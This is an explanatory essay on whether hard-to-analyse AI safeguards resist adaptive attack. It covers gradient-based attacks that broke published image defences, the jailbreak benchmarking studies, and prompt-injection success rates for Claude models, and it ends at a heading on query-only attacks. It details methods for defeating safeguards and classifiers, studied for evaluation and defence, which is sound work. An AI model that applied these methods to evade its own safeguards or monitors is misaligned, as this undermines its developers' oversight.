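# Can AI safety mechanisms that nobody can fully analyse withstand adaptive attack?

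## What is an opaque safety mechanism, and what would make it secure?

AI safety mechanisms, or safeguards, are components meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. When a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, at least one safeguard has worked, and commercial systems often combine several. Most safeguards are neural networks or parts of one. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from an automated training process rather than from engineers' choices. A large network has billions of weights. Engineers can run the network on any input and see the result, but they generally cannot work out from the weights how it will behave on an input nobody has tried.

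A safeguard is an opaque mechanism if no known analysis can derive its behaviour on untested inputs from its description, even when the description is public. Opacity matters more because some users want harmful output and can keep revising a query based on the answers they get. The security field has fairly exact terms for asking whether an opaque mechanism can withstand such users.

### The main kinds of safeguard

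Refusal training changes the AI model itself. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights until it refuses such requests unaided. The model then declines, for example, to write a letter falsely accusing a neighbour of theft. The weights that produce the refusal also produce poems and computer code, so there is no separate refusal component to inspect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough to use alone.

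Classifiers are separate from the model they protect. An input classifier reads each request and blocks harmful ones, such as a question about making nerve agents, before they reach the model. An output classifier reads the answer as it is generated and stops it if it starts to give harmful instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmful only alongside the request. These classifiers are also language models, so they are opaque too.

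A cheaper detector reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a language model computes for every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) on its way to an answer. Google uses such detectors, or probes, in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe takes the list of activations $x_j$ at each of $n$ tokens, multiplies it by a list of learned weights $w$, and averages:

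$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

If the score $s$ passes a threshold, the system intervenes. The probe adds very little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. The probe is opaque because nobody can predict which texts will produce which activations, even though a weighted average is about as simple as a classifier gets and its arithmetic is easy to check.

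Some defences clean an input before it reaches a classifier. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a stop sign too slightly for a human to notice, but the change makes an image classifier label it as a speed limit sign. A purifier first rebuilds the photograph, for instance by adding random noise and then using a second network to remove it. This is intended to remove the attacker's change along with the noise. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes an image classifier that uses neither purification nor the other familiar defence, adversarial training, in which developers generate attacking inputs and train the classifier on them with the correct labels.

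### Four meanings of "hard to analyse"

People call a mechanism hard to analyse for several reasons that have little to do with one another.

A safety mechanism may be opaque because its design is secret. Security engineers call this obscurity, and *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) gives copy-protection software as an example of where it is still common. Obscurity depends on who knows the design, so it ends when someone leaks or reconstructs that design.

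A mechanism can also be opaque when its design is public, because people who read the design still can't understand it. This is opacity in the strict sense, and publishing more of the design does not remove it. For example, anyone can download Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and inspect the seven billion weights of its smallest version, but the weights do not show a reader which harmful requests the model will answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by giving the model fifty harmful requests, a hundred times each, with unchanged wording and a common default setting for randomness. For half of the requests, at least one of the hundred answers counted as a success under criteria that score how specific and convincing an answer is. Another language model did the scoring, and its accuracy at this task is not established.

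A design can also defeat one particular method of attack. Attackers who have a network's weights usually search using gradients, which show how to change each part of the input slightly to make a mistake more likely. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, most tiny changes have no effect and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The gradient search then stops working, though the pictures that fool the classifier may all still exist. This is called gradient masking.

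The remaining case is a design backed by a reduction, a proof that breaking the design would also solve a problem believed to be hard. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme and proved that anyone who could decrypt its messages without the key could also find the prime factors of a very large number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. AI safeguards have few such proofs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), writes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs (a stricter kind than Rabin's, which holds even against unlimited computing power) and that developers adopt many mitigations because these appear to work in practice.

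Only the reduction establishes what every attacker must do. Secrecy, opacity and masked gradients describe what someone currently cannot see or compute, and in the case of opacity, that includes the defender. A single safeguard can also be hard to analyse in more than one way. For example, Anthropic does not publish the weights of its classifiers, and they would still be opaque if they leaked.

### Security as a claim about the worst case

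A mechanism is secure if no attacker with a stated kind of access, stated knowledge and a stated budget can reach a stated goal. Together, these specifications are usually called a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, a claim that covers attackers who may rewrite the network's weights is false, because they can defeat any mechanism.

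The attacker's goal is easy to leave vague, and the measured success rate then depends on how the evaluator defines success. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a language model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96.0% of its targets when success meant an answer without stock refusal phrases, but the rate was 2.7% when success meant a specific and convincing answer to the request. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

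A security claim also needs to be careful about the attacker's budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as ciphers do. But they distinguish an attack beyond all current technology from one that takes a day on a cluster of rented processors. Knowing the price of the second kind of attack may be useful, but a safeguard that can be broken this way is not secure against anyone who can pay.

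What separates all this from ordinary reliability is who picks the inputs. Write $f$ for a classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the penalty for a wrong answer. Reliability concerns the average penalty over the inputs that happen to come along:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

For security, Carlini and colleagues put a maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

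Here the attacker may replace $x$ with any $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ and will choose the most damaging one. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still labels correctly under this attack. For images, $\epsilon$ might limit how far any pixel may change. No such limit applies to text typed into a chatbot, because the user can write anything.

An average is easy to estimate from a sample of some hundreds or thousands of inputs, but a maximum is hard to estimate. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, so the system will almost certainly look like one that never fails. An attacker does not sample at random, and may find the failing input quickly if anything about the system helps locate it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative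 goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

An average is the right measure of how often a safety system disturbs ordinary users, because they are not looking for inputs that trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, report that their system flags 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. An average becomes a problem when it is used to answer a question about attackers. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attacks succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but it does not show that an attack would also fail in a 130th scenario, written by someone who had studied the first 129 failures.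 *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against a cruder version of this mistake, which is to treat evidence that a system survives random corruption as evidence that it survives an adversary.

### What the attacker can see, and whether the attack adapts

Nasr and colleagues sort attackers into three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs but gets numerical scores back, such as a classifier's 0.93 probability that a message is harmful. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final answer, such as whether a message went through. Members of the public using a chatbot normally have this level. NIST calls attacks that use the scores score-based and attacks that use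 only the final answer decision-based, and groups both under query access.

A mechanism that withstands white-box attackers also withstands weaker ones, but withstanding weak attackers doesn't show that it would withstand strong ones. For the same reason, attack success rates (the share of attempts or targets on which the attacker reaches the goal) are not directly comparable between tests with different threat models, as *Physical AI* (2026) stresses. A safeguard with a 5% rate against attackers who saw only its verdicts may well be weaker than one with a 20% rate against attackers who had its weights.

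Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 treatise on military ciphers, holds that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to neural networks, asking evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

An attacker with that knowledge can use it to mount an adaptive attack, an attack designed or adjusted for the particular defence it faces. The attacker can adapt beforehand, by reading how a filter works and building something it should miss, or during the attack, by seeing which attempts came close and varying those. A static test, by contrast, runs a fixed list of attacks, chosen without regard to the defence, and counts how many succeed. Nasr and colleagues complain that tests of language-model defences often reuse published collections of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier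 models. A developer can train on such a collection, or on similar prompts, and score very well.

Testing with a general-purpose search program falls between replaying old attacks and adapting an attack to the defence, and it causes a good deal of confusion. Such a program computes fresh attacks against each new target, but always by the same method. The oscillating-neuron image classifier in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* keeps a robust accuracy of 76.63% on a standard set of small photographs under AutoAttack, a package of this sort. That is a much harder test than a list of old attacks, but nobody adapted the method to oscillating neurons. Carlini and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf attacks, tuned on older defences, can fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

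### How repeated attempts add up

Attackers also get more than one try. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is $1-p$, the chance that $K$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^K$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, so that $p = 0.001$, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 5,000 attempts, that chance is above 99%. A program can easily send that many queries unless the provider notices and closes the account.

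Published success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of an Anthropic model from November 2025, which stronger models have since replaced. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. For the newer Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, where the formula gives about 3%.

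The likely reason is that targets differ. Imagine that an attack succeeds with probability 0.002 per attempt on half of all targets and never succeeds on the other half. The average is still 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts on each target the attacker has beaten about 43% of them instead of the 63% the formula gives, and more attempts can never raise the figure above 50%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success per attempt as an unknown quantity rather than one fixed number. A single-attempt success rate is a rather poor guide to what a patient attacker will achieve, and the formula can overstate it, as it does here.

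The calculation can also badly understate the attacker's chances, because it assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. Someone who spins the dials at random before every try has the example's 0.001 chance each time, and a 63% chance of opening the lock within 1,000 tries. Someone who never repeats a failed combination is certain to open it within 1,000 tries and needs about 500 on average. A thief can do no better than that if each failure reveals only that the combination was wrong. But if each dial clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set one dial at a time and needs thirty tries at most. How much an attacker gains from failures therefore depends on how much each one reveals. The thief who listens for clicks does not need to know how the lock works inside.

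## Does being hard to analyse make a mechanism hard to attack?

People who think that an opaque mechanism must be hard to attack seldom write out their argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. To defeat a mechanism, an attacker must predict how it will behave.
2. Nobody can predict how an opaque mechanism will behave.
3. Therefore nobody can defeat an opaque mechanism.

The conclusion follows only if "predict" has one meaning throughout, and neither of the obvious meanings makes both premises true.

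If predicting a mechanism means deriving its behaviour on untested inputs from its description, then premise 2 is true by the definition of opacity, but premise 1 is false. An attacker who wants to get a harmful request past a filter needs only one wording that works. The attacker doesn't have to know how the filter treats every other wording, or why that one worked.

"Predicting" could also mean finding out what the mechanism does with one particular input. An attacker does need to do this at some point, but opacity doesn't prevent it. Anyone with the weights can run the network on the input, and anyone with query access can submit the input and see the output. So premise 2 is false under this meaning.

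An attacker who doesn't understand a mechanism is limited to guessing at bad inputs only if the mechanism's answer on one input carries no information about its answers on similar inputs, as with a dial lock that never clicks. A useful classifier can't be much like that, because it has to give the same label to two photographs of a dog taken a second apart. Its internal scores therefore mostly change gradually as the picture changes, and an attacker can follow that change without understanding where it comes from.

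### Finding one bad input by following the gradient

Most of the evidence on this point comes from image classifiers, and much of it from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and lorries. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Experimenters usually let the attacker change each number by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. People hardly notice changes this small.

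Write $L(x)$ for the penalty the classifier incurs on picture $x$, and $g_j$ for the slope of $L$ with respect to the $j$-th number. A small change $\delta$ to the picture then alters the penalty by roughly

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{3072} g_j\,\delta_j$$

The attacker raises the penalty most by moving every number the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction its slope points, for a total rise of $\epsilon\sum_j |g_j|$. If the slopes average 0.05 in size, changing one number raises the penalty by only about 0.0016, but changing all 3,072 raises it by about 4.8. If the penalty is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, a rise of 4.8 reduces that probability from 99% to below 1%.

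The approximation holds only close to the starting picture, so practical attacks take many small steps and recompute the slopes after each one. The standard method, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of a step and $\Pi$ pulls any number that has moved too far back to the limit. A computer obtains all 3,072 slopes in one backward pass through the network, which costs little more than running the network forwards. At no point does anyone need to know what a particular weight does.

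Ordinary classifiers are hard to analyse, but this did not protect the one tested in *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020). It labelled 95.3% of untouched CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 0.0% of the same photographs after a PGD attack within the usual limit, which is a typical result for such a classifier.

### How defences break the gradient, and how attackers repair it

Designers responded with defences that PGD failed to break. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many of these defences resisted PGD because of gradient masking. They call masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and they distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

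A shattered gradient does not exist or points the wrong way, often because the output of some part of the defence changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most slight changes to the colour value leave this row the same, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers combined this encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy under an attack they had devised for the purpose.

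Athalye and colleagues got around the jumps with a differentiable stand-in. They ran the real defence forwards, so that they always saw its true output, and substituted a smooth function for the jumping part only when they computed the gradient. For thermometer encoding the stand-in was a ramp that rises gradually where the real encoding jumps. For a purifier $g$, which returns a picture much like the one it received, an even cruder stand-in will do, namely a function that leaves the picture alone. The gradient at a picture $\hat{x}$ then becomes

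$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker purifies the picture with the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still makes progress. The attacker must still use the defence in the forward pass. When the attackers replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the method became many times weaker or failed altogether.

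Under this attack, the accuracy of the thermometer classifier fell from 80% to 30%. The version without adversarial training fell from 50% to zero. A classifier with adversarial training alone labels about half of the photographs correctly under the same limit, so adding the encoding made the classifier less accurate under attack. The designers had trained it against their own weak attack, and it had learnt to resist only that attack.

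Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs. One defence resized every picture by a random amount, then placed it at a random position on a blank background. The attacker knows the range of possible choices but not which one the defence will make. The dimensions the designers gave allow 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers tried an attack on a small set of fixed combinations, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible".

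An attacker doesn't have to go through the combinations. It is enough to raise the penalty on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation drawn from the set $T$, and $k$ is the number of samples the attacker takes at each step. A few samples are often enough. Against another defence, which switched off random parts of the network, $k = 10$ gave useful gradients. The averaging attack cut the classifier's accuracy under the resizing defence from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when the attackers counted a success only if the altered picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

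Gradients vanish or explode when a defence consists of a long loop, because the chain rule makes the gradient through $n$ steps a product of $n$ factors, one per step. Over a thousand steps, factors of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about $10^{-46}$ of its original size, which a computer may round to zero, while factors of 1.1 multiply it by about $10^{41}$.

A change of variables can take the loop out of the calculation. Suppose the purifier $g$ moves every picture onto some set of natural-looking pictures, and that the attacker can find a function $h$ whose outputs already belong to that set. The purifier has nothing to do on these outputs, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and therefore

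$$\nabla_z f(g(h(z))) = \nabla_z f(h(z))$$

The attacker now searches over $z$ instead of over pictures, and the purifier has dropped out. Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest picture that an image generator $G$ can produce. They looked for a $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

where the left-hand term keeps the result close to the original digit $x$, $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between them. They found such pictures every time, with changes on average less than one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore fail completely.

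The real Defense-GAN searches imprecisely for the closest picture, which nudged the attackers' finished pictures away from the places where they worked. The attackers fell back on a differentiable stand-in, which left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy. It kept that accuracy because of a flaw in its purifier, which its designers didn't intend as protection and later users couldn't rely on.

### Nine defences from one conference

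Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued for robustness against white-box attackers, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The study's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, in part, while staying within the limits the designers had set.

Nobody would deploy the six broken defences now, but the study still matters because of how their designers had reasoned. Several had tried and failed to attack their own systems, and had attributed the failure to the difficulty of the calculation. PixelDefend, for example, purifies a picture with a long pixel-by-pixel procedure. Its designers dismissed an attack through the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. They claimed 46% accuracy, but an attack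 that used a stand-in for the purification procedure reduced it to 9%.

An even plainer case concerned a detector that flagged pictures lying unusually far from their neighbours inside the network. Its inventors, who did not present it as a full defence, had tested it with an attack that tried to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score together. The attack succeeded 0% of the time, because the set of nearest neighbours keeps changing as the picture is altered, which the gradient doesn't capture. This result showed only that this particular attack was hard to compute. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made pictures that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary photographs.

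### Why adversarial training survived

The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the attackers could not reduce their robustness below what their designers had claimed. The better-known version, by Mądry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights to minimise the worst-case penalty, which is the average over pictures of the largest penalty that any allowed change to each picture can cause. The training program approximates that largest penalty by rerunning PGD on each picture throughout training.

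PGD gets useful gradients from an adversarially trained network and brings its accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to 47%. Accuracy falls no further because training has removed many of the bad inputs within the perturbation limit, or at least those that gradient attacks can find. Masking gradients leaves the bad inputs in place. Opacity doesn't explain the difference, since nobody can work out either kind of network's behaviour from its weights.

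The gain is also narrow. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) quote figures for a network that its developers had trained against changes of at most 8/255 per value. It kept 49.0% accuracy under such attacks. Accuracy was 19.2% when the limit applied to the total size of the change, and 4.8% when the attacker could shift pixels sideways. Adversarial training protects against roughly the attacks that its designers thought to include, and it considerably lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

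### Defence by chaos

Hill and colleagues wanted to protect an ordinary classifier, the one that PGD had taken from 95.3% to 0.0%, without retraining it. Their purifier uses an energy-based model, a network $U$ that gives low numbers to realistic pictures and higher ones to unrealistic pictures. Each step moves the picture slightly downhill on $U$ and adds a little random noise:

$$X_{k+1} = X_k - \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k) + \tau Z_k$$

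Here $Z_k$ is fresh noise and $\tau$ sets the step size. The purifier takes 1,500 such steps. In the experiments, the full defence repeats the run 150 times from the same starting picture and averages the classifier's scores.

One reason to expect this to erase an attack is that a random process of this sort gradually forgets where it started. Hill and colleagues add another from chaos theory. Take two copies of a picture that differ by a tiny amount $\delta X(0)$, let both evolve, and call the difference after time $t$ $\delta X(t)$. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

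$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|}$$

so the difference grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$. A system with positive $\lambda$ is chaotic. If $\lambda$ were 0.01 per step, for instance, a difference would grow about three-million-fold over 1,500 steps. Hill and colleagues computed the exponent for a range of noise strengths. With weak noise it was zero, above a threshold it became positive, and the strength they use for the defence lies just past the threshold. They conclude that informative gradients cannot pass through the purifier, because it magnifies every small adjustment the attacker makes into an unpredictable difference.

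This is the most exact form of the argument from unpredictability, and designers of ciphers based on chaotic equations have reasoned similarly. The argument has a gap, because a positive exponent shows only that the path of a single picture is hard to predict, while the defence outputs an average over many paths. An average can respond smoothly to its input even when no single path does. In the same way, we can predict that July in Oslo will be warmer than January without being able to forecast the weather there on a given day next July.

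The average must also depend on the starting picture, or the classifier could not label it. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a purifier that erased all information about the input could turn a frog into a lorry. They need enough steps to remove the attacker's change but few enough to keep the picture recognisable as a frog. Some information about the input therefore survives 1,500 chaotic steps. Only testing with attacks can show whether an attacker can use that information, because the exponent doesn't measure this.

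The researchers' own results show that an attacker can still get some useful gradients through the chaos. The defence correctly labelled 84.12% of untouched photographs. Accuracy fell to 78.91% under an attack that ignored the purifier, and to 54.90% under an adaptive attack that combined averaging with a stand-in that leaves the picture unchanged. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded on about a third of the photographs that the defence had labelled correctly. An accuracy of 54.90% is still far better than 0.0%, and better than the 45.8% the researchers list for standard adversarial training. Giving the attack more steps or more samples helped it little.

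But those checks put more effort into one kind of attack, and any attack's result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Later work has not changed the figure. Nie and colleagues repeat the 54.90% in a comparison, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, list the chaotic defence among those they did not test. Croce, Gowal and colleagues did test a closely related defence, and their result was very different from the one its designers had reported.

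### Nine defences that adjust themselves to each input

The related defence, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), also adds noise and then moves the picture towards realistic ones, but in only ten steps. Its designers attacked it with averaging and the same stand-in that Hill and colleagues had used, which treats the purification as if it left the picture unchanged. They measured 69.71% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues noticed that an attacker can compute the gradient through those ten steps directly. When they did so, averaging over 200 samples at each step of the attack, they measured 33.7% robust accuracy.

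Attacking through the stand-in had revealed less than half of the defence's weakness. It is uncertain whether the same holds for 1,500 chaotic steps, since a direct gradient through such a long process might really be useless. However, Nie and colleagues built a purifier that moves pictures by the same kind of noisy downhill steps, using a different network, and it kept only 38.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. This hints that the original may also be weaker than its 54.90% suggests. Until someone mounts a stronger attack on the original, that figure is best read as an upper limit.

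ADP was one of nine defences in the study, all of which adjust either the picture or the network for each input. All nine were less robust than their designers had estimated, and four had less than half of their reported robust accuracy. Five started from a classifier that was already robust. None of these five made its classifier more robust, and four made it slightly less robust. The adjustments also meant that each classification took between 2 and 518 times as much computation.

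One defence corrects the network's activations layer by layer. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because an attacker would have to steer all the corrections towards zero, and because the gradients were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues answered that the defence might fail with the corrections still active, and that an attacker can approximate a gradient. Their attack with an approximate gradient reduced robust accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%, with changes of only 2/255 to each value in the picture. An attacker needs only a picture on which the defence fails, and does not have to undo the mechanism as the designers had assumed.

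Another defence alters each picture slightly to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This cannot correct a wrong answer, because the label stays the same, but it shrinks the gradients and disrupts attacks that use the classifier's scores. Its designers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, and with 10,000 queries per picture they reduced accuracy to 66.6%, which is also what the classifier scored without the defence.

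Some errors had nothing to do with masking. One team built a defence on the opposite of chaos, adding a layer designed to settle into stable states so that small disturbances die away. They reported 57.76% accuracy under attack, against 53.69% for the classifier without the layer. Part of their test ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed the resulting pictures to the defended one. But when AutoAttack fails on a picture, it returns the original by default, so most of the pictures they passed on were unaltered. Croce and colleagues repeated this test on 1,000 photographs and got 60.9%. With properly altered pictures they got 52.2%, slightly below the bare classifier's 53.9%.

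### DiffPure: one defence under several attacks

The defence that Nie and colleagues propose, DiffPure, purifies pictures with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. It first mixes the attacked picture $x_a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon$$

A larger $t^*$ means a smaller $\alpha$ and more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise increases, attacked pictures as a group become statistically more like clean ones. But the theorem doesn't quantify the difference that remains at the noise level used. The designers can't simply add more noise, because that would obscure the frog too.

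The noise does not hide so small an attack, even if it changes each number by more than the attacker does. Suppose the noise typically moves each of the 3,072 numbers by five units and the attacker moves each by one. The attacker's changes all push towards the same mistake, while the noise moves the numbers in unrelated directions and mostly cancels out. Measured along the attacker's chosen direction, the attack is therefore $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55 units, and the noise is about five. The denoising steps may still remove much of the attacker's change.

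To attack the whole system, a tester needs a gradient through every denoising step. The obvious way to calculate it requires storing the result of each step, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process and needs only a fixed amount of memory. In theory the result is exact. Against AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 photographs. The best comparable network with adversarial training had 65.24%.

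Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method was producing inaccurate gradients, since it is only as accurate as its numerical solver and small errors can accumulate. They replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed the gradient directly through it. This gradient is approximate because it belongs to a slightly different process, but it made the attack much stronger. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with averaging was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

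DiffPure's designers did not intend it to mask gradients, and they had put more work into their attack than most. The masking came from how the gradients were calculated. Later work supports this diagnosis. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against such purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high randomness and high memory use. Gradient checkpointing is a simple remedy for the memory problem, because the computer stores only some of the steps and recalculates the others as needed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it to compute exact gradients, and again found DiffPure weaker than its designers had claimed.

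A more severe result came from one of the DiffBreak attacks, which Kassis and colleagues published in 2025. The attack makes broad, gradual changes across a picture and uses a measure of visibility to keep them hard to notice. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran it on a version of DiffPure, whose accuracy fell to 0.0%. They used only 64 photographs and were promoting a rival purifier, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The result does fit how DiffPure works. Its designers expected an attack to consist of small local details, which noise removes first, and a broad change has few of those.

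The attacker had different permissions in the low-frequency attack, so the zero is not a continuation of the fall from 70.64% to 46.84%. The attacker could change some colour values by much more than 8/255, provided that the picture as a whole still looked right. The CIFAR-10 results are as follows:

| Attack on DiffPure | Source of the gradient | Limit on changes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
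| PGD with averaging, Lee and Kim | Stand-in that leaves the picture alone | 8/255 per value | 81.45% |
| PGD with averaging, Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 8/255 per value | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 8/255 per value | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim | Shortened process | 8/255 per value | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaging, Lee and Kim | Shortened process | 8/255 per value | 46.84% |
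| Low-frequency attack, Wesego and Rooshenas | Whole purifier | Visibility, with no cap per value | 0.0% |

Five of the six rows share a limit, and the defence is essentially the same throughout, so the spread between 81.45% and 46.84% reflects how good the attack was. The last row raises doubt about whether 8/255 per value was ever the right limit. A real attacker who wants to fool a camera system without alarming a human cares about what people notice and doesn't have to keep the change to each pixel within a set limit.

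Computing the right gradient also remains a problem. Some purifiers solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Wesego and Rooshenas found that tests of these purifiers still severely overstate robustness when the tester leaves part of that inner calculation out of the gradient.

### What remains after a proper attack

Some of these defences keep part of their robustness under attack, so their strength did not come only from being hard to analyse. The classifier under ADP has no robustness of its own, yet ADP kept 33.7% under direct gradients. DiffPure, at 46.84%, is about level with early adversarial training and needs no attacked pictures for training. Further effort may not lower these numbers much. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with full gradients and found that, beyond a certain point, more steps and more averaging produced no additional successes. The most likely explanation is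 that purification removes some harmful changes, so fewer bad inputs exist within the limit, which is also why adversarial training works.

A defender might also value how much computation these attacks require. Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence's extra computation could become a strength if it increased the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. Hill and colleagues' published settings allow a rough estimate for the chaotic purifier. To classify one photograph, the defender runs 1,500 steps 150 times, or 225,000 steps. An attack makes 50 adjustments, each requiring 15 runs of 1,500 steps, or about 1.1 million steps in all. The attacker therefore does about five times as much purifying as the defender for a single classification, and about 25 times as much with the five restarts the researchers allowed.

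Testing all 10,000 photographs took four consumer graphics cards about two and a half days, or roughly a minute and a half of one card's work per photograph. That is a nuisance for a researcher who has to test the whole collection, but would hardly hinder an attacker who needs only one picture to work. Athalye and colleagues do not count such delays as robustness at all. They regard two defences as equally robust even if an attack takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other. That is too strict where an attacker needs thousands of successes on a small budget. But the defender cannot gain much of an advantage this way, because doubling the number of purification steps roughly doubles the computation for both sides.

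## What can an attacker learn from queries alone?

Most of the attacks on image classifiers described so far used the network's weights. Someone who sends pictures to an online classifier doesn't have the weights, but the classifier's answers still contain much of the same information. How quickly an attacker can extract it depends on how detailed each answer is, and on whether the attacker wants one misclassified input or a copy of the whole mechanism.

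### Estimating a gradient from scores

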